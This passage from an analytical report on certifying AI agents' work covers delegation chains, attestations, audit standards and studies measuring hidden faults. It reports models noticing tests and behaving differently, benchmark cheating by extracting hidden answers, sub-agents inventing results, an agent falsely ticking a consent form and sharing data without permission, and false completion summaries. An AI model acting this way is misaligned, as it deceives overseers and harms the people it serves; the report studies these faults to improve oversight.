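A certificate for one kind of work provides little evidence about another. The FRC lists a materially different use case as a reason to recertify a tool, and the Global Harmonization Task Force lists a change of application as a reason to revalidate a process.

The range of work can also shift without anyone deciding to use the agent differently. Suppose an agent produces faulty designs for 1% of ordinary estates and 20% of estates on floodplains. If floodplains make up 5% of the test cases, the overall failure rate is about 2%. If the firm then wins more work on floodplains and they become 40% of its jobs, the rate rises to almost 9%, even though the agent hasn't changed. The firm would have noticed the risk if it had recorded test results separately for each kind of site, but it would have had to know that floodplains were worth separating.

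This is a bigger problem for agents than for welding machines, because people value agents for doing varied, open-ended work. Recent evidence gives little reason to assume that success carries over from one kind of task to another. The models that METR found able to finish a week's work did badly at designing AI evaluations. OpenAI's agents completed a smaller share of their longer research tasks than of their shorter ones, so a firm that had tested them only on the shorter tasks would have overestimated them on the longer ones.

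Firms can limit which jobs a tool is used for. The FRC recommends telling staff which criteria a job must meet before they use a tool on it, and says that certification may show where the tool performs badly. The drainage firm could use the agent only for estates below a certain size, on mapped soils and outside floodplains, and give the rest to engineers. This makes the test results more relevant, but the firm loses some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

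One-off jobs have no suitable history. Drug manufacturers have a similar problem with medicines for rare diseases, which they may make too rarely to complete normal validation before selling any. The FDA sometimes allows them to release batches while validation continues, with careful oversight and rapid follow-up of complaints, though it expects this to be rare. An engineer with an unusual AI-designed project could likewise treat it as a trial and check it much more closely than the agent's routine work.

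### Behaviour outside the test

The FDA wants manufacturers to make their qualification batches under normal conditions, with the staff who will routinely do each step. Otherwise, the results might show only what the factory can achieve when everyone makes a special effort. Steel and bacteria behave the same way whether or not anyone is running a test, but people may not, and some machines don't. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

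A language model can also respond to signs of a test, such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy set of files. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported safety tests in which a model wrote that the situation might be a test. A model that notices a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but testers can't assume that it will.

Running more tests of the same kind does not help. Suppose the drainage agent calculates every branch when a job looks like a test but skips the side branches on 10% of ordinary jobs. It would pass every test. The rule of three would put its failure rate below 1% after 300 tests and below 0.1% after 3,000, but the true rate in use would still be 10%.

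The difficulty is greatest for tests of conduct. The Global Harmonization Task Force describes challenge tests, in which a manufacturer creates a problem to see whether a safeguard works, for example by cutting the power to test a backup supply. A firm could similarly leave a working password in an old email and see whether the data sub-agent uses it, but a password that is so easy to find could lead the sub-agent to recognize the test.

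One remedy is to choose which real jobs to check only after the agent has finished them, so the agent can't predict which ones the firm will check. If the agent skipped calculations on 10% of its jobs and the firm examines 50 finished jobs at random, the chance of finding at least one with skipped calculations is over 99%. The firm needs the calculation files to do this check, and should hold back the designs until it is complete or be ready to recall them.

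These checks would form part of continued monitoring, which the FRC also recommends for AI tools. The Global Harmonization Task Force allows manufacturers to use historical data in a validation, but warns that records showing only passes and failures are usually not adequate. A list of drainage designs that passed inspection would have the same weakness, since it would not show how close any of them came to failing. A lack of complaints would be even less informative. A storm that occurs on average once in a hundred years has only about a 5% chance of arriving within five years, so an agent could undersize pipes on every estate for years before a street flooded.

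## The view that each party should vouch for the one below it

A firm can validate an agent in advance only if it knows which agent will do the work. In a long delegation chain, the drainage agent might hire a rainfall specialist halfway through the job, from a company the engineer has never heard of. The drainage agent knows whom it hired and is better placed to check the specialist's work. It can then pass a signed attestation up the chain with the result, so that the engineer deals only with the party directly below. Tomašev and colleagues have worked out a detailed version of this scheme for AI agents.

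### Splitting the work until someone can check it

Their starting rule, "contract-first decomposition", is that a party should delegate a task only if somebody can check the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the party keeps splitting the task until an available method, such as a software test or a formal proof, can check each piece. Suppose the drainage agent needs the hundred-year rainfall for the site. If it orders this as one task, it gets a single number with no evidence of where it came from. It could instead order the gauge readings, which it can compare with the public archive, and separately order the curve fitted to them, which it can recompute.

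The two sides also agree before the work starts on what evidence the worker will return. In one example from Tomašev and colleagues, a request requires a signed test log and a cryptographic proof, and an agent that can't produce the proof must decline the job. When they wrote in February 2026, Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents find and hire one another, did not support this. It accepted a task marked as complete without further verification, and its messages had no standard place for a proof or a chain of signatures.

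Splitting the task helps less with judgment. However the agent divides the work, one piece will still require somebody to decide whether past rainfall is a good guide to the next 60 years. Each piece can also pass its own check when the combined result is wrong. For example, the gauge readings may be genuine and the curve correct, but the gauge may stand on the dry side of a hill. Nobody will notice unless choosing the gauge was one of the tasks somebody had to check.

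### One wrong storm

Let A be the engineering firm, B the vendor of the drainage agent, and C the rainfall company. B checks C's result and uses it in the design. B then delivers the drawings with the attestations it has collected. A checks B's own work and uses the attestations to judge whether B properly checked C. A has no contract with C and never examines C's work directly.

Suppose C supplies the ten-year rainfall but labels it as the hundred-year figure. B's agent confirms only that the file has the right format and the number is plausible, then signs. It sizes every pipe correctly for the figure it was given, so the pipes are too small for a hundred-year storm. The engineer recalculates some pipes from the same figure, gets the same diameters, confirms that the signatures are genuine and seals the plans. Three years later a street floods, causing $200,000 of damage.

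Liability follows the contracts, so the client claims from A, A from B, and B from C. Tomašev and colleagues insist that no party can escape liability by blaming its subcontractor. This works as long as each company can be made to pay. If C's contract limits its liability to $50,000, B bears the other $150,000, and if B has gone out of business, A bears the whole loss.

The chain failed when B checked C's figure, and the framework is unclear about how A could have discovered this. Tomašev and colleagues have B sign a report on C's performance when they discuss monitoring, but have A look at an attestation signed by C when they discuss verification. C's signature shows only that C vouched for its own number, not that B compared it with anything. To show that, B would have to sign a statement of what it did, such as recomputing the curve from the gauge readings, and preferably attach the calculation.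 Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring, which amounts to process validation for the checker.

### How auditors rely on other auditors

Auditors of multinational companies work in similar chains. A London firm may audit a group whose Brazilian subsidiary has a different auditor, and the group's accounts include the subsidiary's figures. Auditing standards offer two ways to handle this.

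The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), or ISA 600, keeps the London partner responsible for the whole opinion. The partner must determine that the Brazilian auditors are competent and have enough time. The partner also takes responsibility for directing, supervising and reviewing their work, especially in the riskiest areas. The Brazilian auditors report whether they did the requested work and followed the ethical rules, and what errors or suspected fraud they found. The London team then decides whether to read more of their files or order further tests. If the partner has serious concerns about the Brazilian auditors, the London team must obtain the evidence without them.

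ISA 600 also guards against small errors that add up. Suppose an error of $10 million would mislead investors, and the auditors of four subsidiaries each tolerate errors up to that size. If each misses an error of $4 million, the group's accounts are wrong by $16 million, though no subsidiary exceeded the limit. The group auditor must therefore set a lower limit for each subsidiary than for the group. A drainage agent that lets each sub-agent round flows down needs a similar precaution.

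The US standard, PCAOB's *AS 1206*, allows the lead auditor to divide responsibility with another firm. The audit report must name that firm and state how much of the company it audited, for example as a share of total assets. In the standard's model wording, the lead auditor's opinion on that part is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". According to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB OKs Changes in the Oversight of Audits Involving Outside Auditors*, the lead auditor does not supervise the other firm's work, and such arrangements are uncommon.

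The lead auditor must still make sure that somebody tests how the subsidiary's accounts were combined with the group's. It must also get a written statement that Firm ABC is independent and licensed, and determine that the firm knows the relevant standards. If the lead auditor can't divide responsibility, perhaps because it doubts the other firm's qualifications, it must do the necessary work itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw from the audit.

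These standards give investors different information. A report under ISA 600 must not mention the other auditors unless the law requires it, so an investor has one firm to hold responsible but can't tell that another firm audited, say, 30% of the assets. A divided report discloses this, but the investor then has to decide how far to trust the other firm. *AS 1205*, the PCAOB's earlier standard, explained that naming the other firm does not qualify the opinion and only shows who was responsible for what.

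The framework for AI agents combines parts of both. A is liable to its client for everything below it, as under ISA 600, but it knows C's work only through what B hands over. The London partner, by contrast, can direct the Brazilian auditors and read their files.

The drainage engineer could follow either standard, by examining C's rainfall analysis and taking responsibility for it, or by stating on the plans that the design relies solely on C's report. That statement would be honest, but it is useful only if readers can find out who C is and whether it is competent. Firm ABC has a licence and must confirm that it followed PCAOB standards, whereas a rainfall agent that won the job in an automated auction may have no comparable credentials.

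### What a signature, a chip and a proof can show

Software can attach three kinds of technical evidence to an attestation. The simplest is a digital signature. C keeps a secret number, called a private key, and combines it with the file to compute the signature. Anyone with C's public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. Unless somebody stole the key, C can't later deny having sent the ten-year rainfall. A valid signature doesn't show that the number is correct.

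Trusted hardware can show which software ran. The processor loads a program into a protected area, computes a hash of it, and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The recipient compares the hash with the approved program's hash. A match does not show that the program is correct or that its data are true, and the recipient has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's protection.

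A succinct cryptographic proof shows that a stated program, given stated inputs, produced a particular output. The party that runs the program translates the program's steps into equations and produces a short file, which others can check much faster than they could rerun the program. Like Freivalds' test, the check has a tiny chance of accepting a false claim. The proof can keep some of the inputs secret, so a vendor could provide a proof without revealing its model.

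| Evidence | What it shows about the rainfall figure | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | C sent this figure | The figure itself, and whether anyone checked it |
| Trusted hardware | The approved program was running | The program, the gauge readings or the chip's protection |
| Cryptographic proof | The stated program turned the stated readings into this figure | The program or the gauge readings |

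None of these prevents selective reporting. An agent can run its calculation several times and prove only the run whose result it prefers, so the engineer would have to settle the assumptions before the first run.

Technical evidence can also partly support a conduct claim. In an opinion piece published by the *Technology Innovation Institute*, which she heads, Aaraj (2026) argues that a company's policies are not evidence of what its agents did, and that outsiders often can't validate its logs. She proposes combining trusted hardware with tamper-resistant records and identity checks to show that an agent used only authorized data and tools. This would work only if everything the agent did passed through the attested software. Tomašev and colleagues propose access tokens that each party can restrict further before passing them on, so that a sub-agent might be able to read only one folder.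 But a token limits only the access it grants, so to stop a sub-agent from using a stolen password, the firm would also need to block logins it had not approved.

Signing a file takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second, but proving what a large language model computed takes far longer. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the overhead of such proofs for large models as substantial in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Trusted hardware adds less overhead, but the provider must have the right equipment. The zkLLM developers reported in 2024 that their system could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. Without the proof, such a pass usually takes a second or less on similar equipment. Researchers have since published faster methods, but an agent working for days may make thousands of calls to a much larger model.

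### When a provider switches the model

A company that sells access to a language model usually returns only text, so customers can't see which model wrote it. The provider could charge for an expensive model and answer some requests with a cheaper one. When it lists the expensive model on an invoice, it is in effect vouching that it used that model. Researchers have tested whether such claims are true.

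Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers, and tested 24 models sold by three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with the answers of known models. Another three differed substantially from the official versions. On medical exam questions, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84%, while the services selling it under that name scored about 37%.

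Zhang and colleagues do not extend these results to the other 14 services, and unofficial resellers are a poor guide to how often ordinary providers switch models. A fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of a switch but not proof, and it doesn't show that the operator intended to deceive anyone. A passing result applies only to the period of the test, because the service could change models the next day.

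Contracts would have been little help to the customers, because even one with conclusive evidence might have had nobody to sue. Fifteen of the 17 services were run by individuals who gave no clear information about who they were, and four of the services had closed by the time the study was written up.

Cai and colleagues examined how a provider could replace the advertised model without being caught. It might use a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They trained text classifiers to distinguish the original models from quantized ones, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy. A provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

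*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for catching providers that switch models on only some requests. The auditor sends only 200 prompts, then runs the advertised model on its own machine to measure how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all the answers more surprising or all of them less, so the test first adjusts for this shift. It then counts the answers that are still extremely surprising and flags the provider if there are too many.

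In 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting a cheaper model that answered 10% of requests. It wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, and the computing took a few minutes. An earlier method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected none of the switches in TokenRhythm's main comparison, though the company ran its own adaptation of it.

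The test requires a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it on models that developers keep private. It also misses some substitutions. Under ordinary user settings, it never detected an older version of the advertised model, served by its own developer, when that version answered 10% of requests. When the older version answered 25%, the test caught it only 7% of the time. The drainage engineer may care less about this switch than about one to a much weaker model, but a provider's claim to have used the newer version would still be false.

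### Several signatures and one check

The engineer can't tell from three valid signatures on the rainfall figure whether all three parties checked it or only the first did, and might assume that all three did. Suppose a careful check by any one of them catches 40% of wrong figures. If all three check independently, 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of the wrong figures get through. If the second and third parties only confirm that the signature below theirs is genuine, 60% get through.

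Parties whose agents run on the same model may fall somewhere in between, because they tend to miss the same errors. Shared errors also weaken another method that Tomašev and colleagues discuss, in which several agents judge a result and those in the majority share a reward. The reward discourages careless answers, but agents that miss the same error can form a majority for the wrong answer. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against depending on a small number of models.

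*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026), a theoretical paper, proposes rating a delegation chain by its lowest-rated member. This would stop a highly rated agent from winning difficult work and passing it to a poorly rated one. But the rating doesn't account for the chain's length, and every extra party adds another chance of failure.

### When a penalty makes checking worthwhile

Baxi would also make an agent liable for violations by any sub-agent it hires, which gives the agent a reason to check the sub-agent first. Checking is worthwhile for B if it costs less than it saves on average. That saving is *q* × *d* × *f* × *L*, where *q* is the chance that C's figure is wrong, *d* is the chance that B's check would catch the error, *f* is the chance that an error B misses later costs B money, and *L* is the amount B would then pay.

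Suppose 2% of C's figures are wrong, B's check would catch 90% of the errors, and checking costs $600. B is liable for five years, and any storm larger than the one the pipes were sized for causes a $200,000 flood. If C supplied the ten-year rainfall, the chance of such a storm is 10% each year, or about 41% over the five years.

| Error and contract | Chance that B has to pay within five years | Amount B pays | Average saving from checking |
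|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year rainfall, full liability | 41% | $200,000 | about $1,470 |
| Ten-year rainfall, liability capped | 41% | $50,000 | about $370 |
| Fifty-year rainfall, full liability | 10% | $200,000 | about $350 |

B has a financial reason to check only in the first case. With the cap, B saves money by signing without looking. The same is true if C makes a smaller error, such as supplying the fifty-year rainfall, because the flood will probably come after B's liability ends. A company with only $50,000 in assets has much the same incentive as one with a $50,000 cap.

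The framework's payment scheme has a similar weakness. B deposits a bond before starting and loses it if A successfully challenges the work within an agreed period. After that, Tomašev and colleagues rely mainly on damage to B's reputation as the penalty. This suits work whose faults appear quickly, such as software that crashes, better than work such as laying pipes, whose faults may not appear until a severe storm decades later.

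A can strengthen B's incentive by checking some of the work too. If A thoroughly rechecks one in six rainfall figures at random, and B must pay $200,000 for any error that A finds, then B's $600 check breaks even without any flood. The contract would have to impose this payment for the error itself, because ordinary compensation would cover only the cost of correcting the plans if nobody had built anything yet.

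Automatic penalties can punish honest parties too. A provider that *API-TAIL* wrongly flags 6.9% of the time would fail a monthly test about once every 14 months, even if it never switched models. A customer should treat a failed test as a reason to investigate before demanding money.

Liability compensates for a loss but doesn't show that the work was sound. A company's willingness to accept liability can still be indirect evidence that it was. A company that charges $2,000 for a design and accepts full liability loses money if more than one design in a hundred leads to a $200,000 claim. If it signs anyway, it probably expects fewer claims than that, provided it has the money or insurance to pay them.

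For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask a person for new authority. The client then has one party to claim from. They also warn against putting human experts in a chain just to absorb the blame for results they cannot control. An engineer who seals the drainage plans because B's contract promises compensation would be close to that position, since the state board could still discipline the engineer for a design nobody had properly checked.

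## How often acceptable outputs hide faulty or improper work

An engineer who seals drainage plans after output inspection alone assumes that few of the plans that pass result from faulty or improper work. If so, the other four approaches add a lot of cost for little benefit. The rates in the earlier drainage example were illustrative, but researchers have begun to measure real rates for AI agents, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method.

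The studies' results range from about one in ten to more than eight in ten, partly because some looked for faulty products and others looked for unsound steps or broken rules.

### Code that passes its tests

Software provides the most data on faulty outputs that pass a check, because programmers routinely test code by running it against tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, a model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code) without seeing the tests. The patch passes if it makes certain failing tests succeed and leaves the rest of the program working.

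In a study published in March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written patches, nearly as they would in real life. The patches covered 95 of the 500 problems and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them.

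METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68% to allow for differences of opinion among maintainers. A model with 34% of its patches accepted, for example, scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

Some of those patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, which matters more to people who maintain the code than to a client who wants one bug fixed. But minor complaints don't explain the gap. METR also asked how close each patch was to being acceptable, and the results were similar when it counted every patch more than 80% of the way there as a success.

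In the drainage example, about one in 16 designs that passed the weaker inspection came from an unsound chain. If a project had accepted these AI patches on the tests alone, about half of the patches it accepted would have been unacceptable. But the maintainers found the faults by reading the patches, without any record of how the models had worked. The study is therefore evidence against relying on one quick check, and it supports inspecting the same output more carefully.

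The METR study also covers fairly small jobs, for which the human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average. The models had one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better.

Tests can also reject sound work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. One test required a function called "get_annotation", but that name was not in the problem description, so a patch that did the same job under another name would fail.

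OpenAI chose these problems because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. METR found less evidence of unfair tests. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a patch for only one of those problems. Both findings can be right, because an unfair test may reject a patch that was bad anyway, and 27 problems are a small sample.

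OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, as before. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. There may be more such tasks, because an automated filter chose which tasks the engineers saw based partly on failed attempts, and a test that wrongly passes a patch leaves no failed attempt.

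Tests that reject sound patches waste effort, and training a model on them rewards it for guessing unstated requirements. But incomplete fixes that pass are a more serious problem for a certifier, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

### Research papers without a test suite

No program can test whether a research paper is good, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used human graders. The researchers gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Each original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper on the same question as they would a conference submission.

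The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had run hundreds of experiments without human help, but they relied on small or artificial data sets and drew conclusions that the results didn't support. One agent tried a few ways to detect a change in a model's input data, and when those failed, it argued that no method of that kind could work.

Someone who had spent months on the question could see these faults in the finished papers, but a less expert reviewer might have missed them. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside AI tool, recommended accepting early drafts, though a separate AI reviewer that the researchers had set up never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision.

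Other faults were not visible in the papers. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found five cases in which a sub-agent had invented or misreported results. The main agent, which had been told to double-check such work, caught all five before the final draft. In one run, an agent also saved an access token, which works like a password, among the project's files.

The study can't estimate how often acceptable papers hide faults, because two papers are far too few and neither was acceptable. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, although a further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same weaknesses.

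### Correct answers from unsound steps

Language models could reach the right answer to a school mathematics problem through wrong reasoning well before anyone used them as agents. With agents, the wrong step may be hard to find among hours of searching. Wang, Feng and colleagues (*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching for sources and combining what they find. They ran three models in two agent systems on 465 questions from public benchmarks, for a total of 2,790 runs.

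They divided each run into stretches of work with a single aim, such as finding a source or comparing candidates. They counted a stretch as an error if it introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected how the run reached its answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses did not count. Two language models proposed possible errors, and two human experts checked them against the run.

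Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, 36.9% contained at least one error. An agent might read in a search result that a bridge opened in 1932 and build the rest of its answer on that date without opening the page. If the date happens to be right, the answer may be too.

A correct answer multiplied the odds that the work behind it was sound by about 3.6. Across all runs, 67.7% contained an error and 32.3% were sound, which is odds of about 0.48 to 1. Among runs with a correct answer, 63.1% were sound, or 1.71 to 1. In the drainage example, a pass multiplied the odds by 1.63 in the weaker inspection and by 19.6 in the stronger one. The researchers had an answer key, which a certifier doesn't have, so a certifier would probably learn less from an ordinary inspection of the answers.

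The questions came from tests with known answers, and the models date from 2025, so the 36.9% may not apply to a consultant's report or to current agents. That figure also depends on what the experts counted as an error. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much people or models can differ in that judgment. The researchers studied experts' annotations of errors in several agents' work on industrial tasks, and sorted the errors into five types, involving facts, references, logic, procedure and scope. Agreement between judges was 0.456, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

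Badave and colleagues also looked for warning signs of such errors, and the best was a rating of how clearly the agent explained and justified its actions. Given one run with an error and one without, this rating would pick out the faulty run about 91% of the time, compared with 69% for the best classifier trained on whole runs. An engineer who receives only the finished drawings has no explanations to rate.

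### Finished tasks and broken rules

τ-bench is a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. It scores an agent mainly by whether the company's database ends in the right state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, also checked whether the agent obeyed the company's policy, described the policy and the customer's data accurately, and did what it claimed to have done. Finally, they checked whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. The last column shows how many of the successes failed at least one of these checks.

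| Model and setting | Tasks completed | Completed with no violation | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In the shop, Mistral's model completed more tasks than Kimi but fewer of them properly. A company that chose between the two by looking at completed orders would have picked the one that broke more rules.

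Many of these violations would be visible to someone. Mistral's model often invented prices or flight details, which the customer could read in the chat. Whether such a fault counts as hidden depends on whether the certifier checks the messages as well as the database. If an agent cancels a ticket against the airline's rules, the final record may look like any other cancellation.

Another AI model, GPT-5, judged most of the violations. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the judgments for each model. That check gives little indication of how many violations the judge missed. The researchers also treated every violation as equally serious, so an unanswered question disqualified a run just as an unauthorized refund did.

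Counting formal breaches can raise the rate further. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a perfect score on a later version of τ-bench. In 48 of them (83%), the agent broke at least one procedural rule. One common breach was writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. Such a breach would matter little to a customer whose flight was booked correctly.

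The rules in *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) are harder to dismiss. It has 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which an agent helps a patient obtain care from insurers, clinics and suppliers. The agent needs permission for protected actions, such as sharing records, and evidence for the facts it uses. Software checks each action as it happens. Fourteen models attempted each case three times, and 921 of the 1,974 runs achieved everything the patient needed. The agent broke a rule in 254 of those successful runs, or 28%.

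The most common fault was a missing permission, usually the patient's consent. In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter agreed when the agent asked to contact his primary care office. The agent then ticked a box on the consent form to say that he had reviewed how to withdraw his consent, though it had never discussed this with him. Later it gave his date of birth and insurance number to a wheelchair clinic that he had not authorized it to contact. All 16 runs that succeeded in this case contained a false statement on the consent form. An inspector who saw only the finished file would have found a completed form, which looks like evidence that the agent followed the procedure.

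Success was weaker evidence of proper work on harder cases. Agents broke a rule in 11% of successful runs on the easiest cases, 24% on the middle group and 45% on the hardest. Successful runs with a violation averaged 80 steps and the others 56, so the agents weren't saving effort. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same case, the improper ones were still about six steps longer. Looking for suspiciously quick work would not have helped much to find violations.

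The agents' own reports were not reliable either. Agents clearly claimed in 717 closing summaries that the case was complete, but 32% of those summaries came from runs that had not met every requirement.

Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two of the models a verified route through each case. The share of runs that met every requirement rose from 30% to 92% for one model and from 44% to 97% for the other. Agents may therefore break far fewer rules on routine work, where the steps are already set out, than on work where they have to work out the steps themselves.

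The 47 cases come from one company's platform, and Vasudevan and colleagues present them as a set of challenges, not a representative sample. They also give no figures for human advocates, who may sometimes go beyond a patient's consent too, so 28% could be much worse than ordinary practice or close to it.

### High scores from cheating

An agent can also break the rules of the test. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

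| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the model could do jobs that take a person more than six working weeks, but METR's usual method gives about a day and a half. METR does not consider either of these figures, or a third estimate, a robust measurement.

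The table shows that the cheating was concentrated where it most affected the result, though it doesn't show how often the model cheated. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks, so every attempt it had recorded on those tasks involved cheating. These tasks were the closest in length to the jobs that clients might most want to delegate.

The tasks were software problems with automatic scoring. A drainage job has no hidden answer file to copy, though an agent could still learn to satisfy its inspector. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It counted only the cheating it detected, so the true amount may be higher.

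A model can also pass a test by remembering or copying the answer, which is no evidence that it can fix a new bug. In OpenAI's first audit, every model examined could reproduce parts of some SWE-bench problems or their original solutions, which it had seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

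### Invented references in a government report

Most of this evidence comes from simulated work, but some failures have occurred in paid professional work. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report that it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 to produce. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to the Associated Press article *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, alerted the media, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee.

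Rudge found the problem without needing Deloitte's files. According to Accounting Times, he found more than a dozen invented items attributed to his own colleagues. Inspecting the output exposed the problem, but only after Deloitte had put its name to the report and the department had published it. Anyone at either organization could have looked up the references beforehand.

In this case, it was also clear from the finished text that no one had checked at least one of the report's citations against its source, because the cited paper doesn't exist.

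According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service, and wrote that the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, but correct references in the second version don't show what Deloitte based its recommendations on when it wrote the first.

The case became public because the errors were easy to confirm and a reader happened to know the people cited. Faults that are less obvious, or that no such reader sees, may never become public. The number of known scandals is therefore only a minimum for the number of faulty reports, and it does not measure the share of reports that are faulty.

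### Measuring the rate in professional work

Researchers could measure the rate for drainage designs by randomly sampling 400 from all those that agents produced and engineers sealed over a year. Specialists would then review each job using the drawings, the full log, the calculation files and records that the agent did not control, such as the county's list of logins.

The specialists would give separate verdicts on the product, process and conduct claims. They would also grade each fault by seriousness, so that a missing date counted less than an undersized pipe. If 5% of the designs had a serious hidden fault, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within about two percentage points of the true figure.

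The same specialists should review designs that people produced without AI, ideally without knowing which designs involved AI. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted, and without that comparison the AI patches would have looked even worse. Researchers would also need a sample of the designs that engineers refused to seal, because the sealed designs alone show what share of approved designs are faulty, but not how much faulty work the inspection stops or how much sound work it rejects.

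The specialists will also miss some faults. To estimate how many, researchers could plant known faults in a few extra jobs. If the specialists found 80% of the planted faults and reported real ones in 20% of the jobs, about 25% of the jobs would actually contain faults, assuming that real faults were as easy to find as planted ones and that there were no false alarms. Two specialists should review each job independently, because experts can disagree about what counts as an error.

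If each review took 20 hours, reviewing each of the 400 sealed designs twice would take 16,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one person. Firms would also have to hand over records that might expose them to claims. A pilot study of 50 jobs would take 2,000 hours. It could not distinguish a rate of 4% from 6%, but it could usually distinguish 5% from 30%, because the specialists would expect to find two or three faulty jobs at 5% and about 15 at 30%.

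## Whether reviewers find more faults when they see the record

The specialists in that survey would read the full log of every job, which is worth the time only if logs help people find faults. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* on AI scientist systems, which plan and run an experiment and write a paper about it with little or no human help. They examined how two of these systems worked, then measured how many faults an AI reviewer caught with and without the record.

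### What the two systems did

Luo and colleagues invented a task for Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, so that neither system could have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule such as "exactly three triangles" decides whether the right answer is accept or reject. The system has to build a program that learns to predict the answers, and it gets separate sets of items for training the program, tuning it and running the final test.

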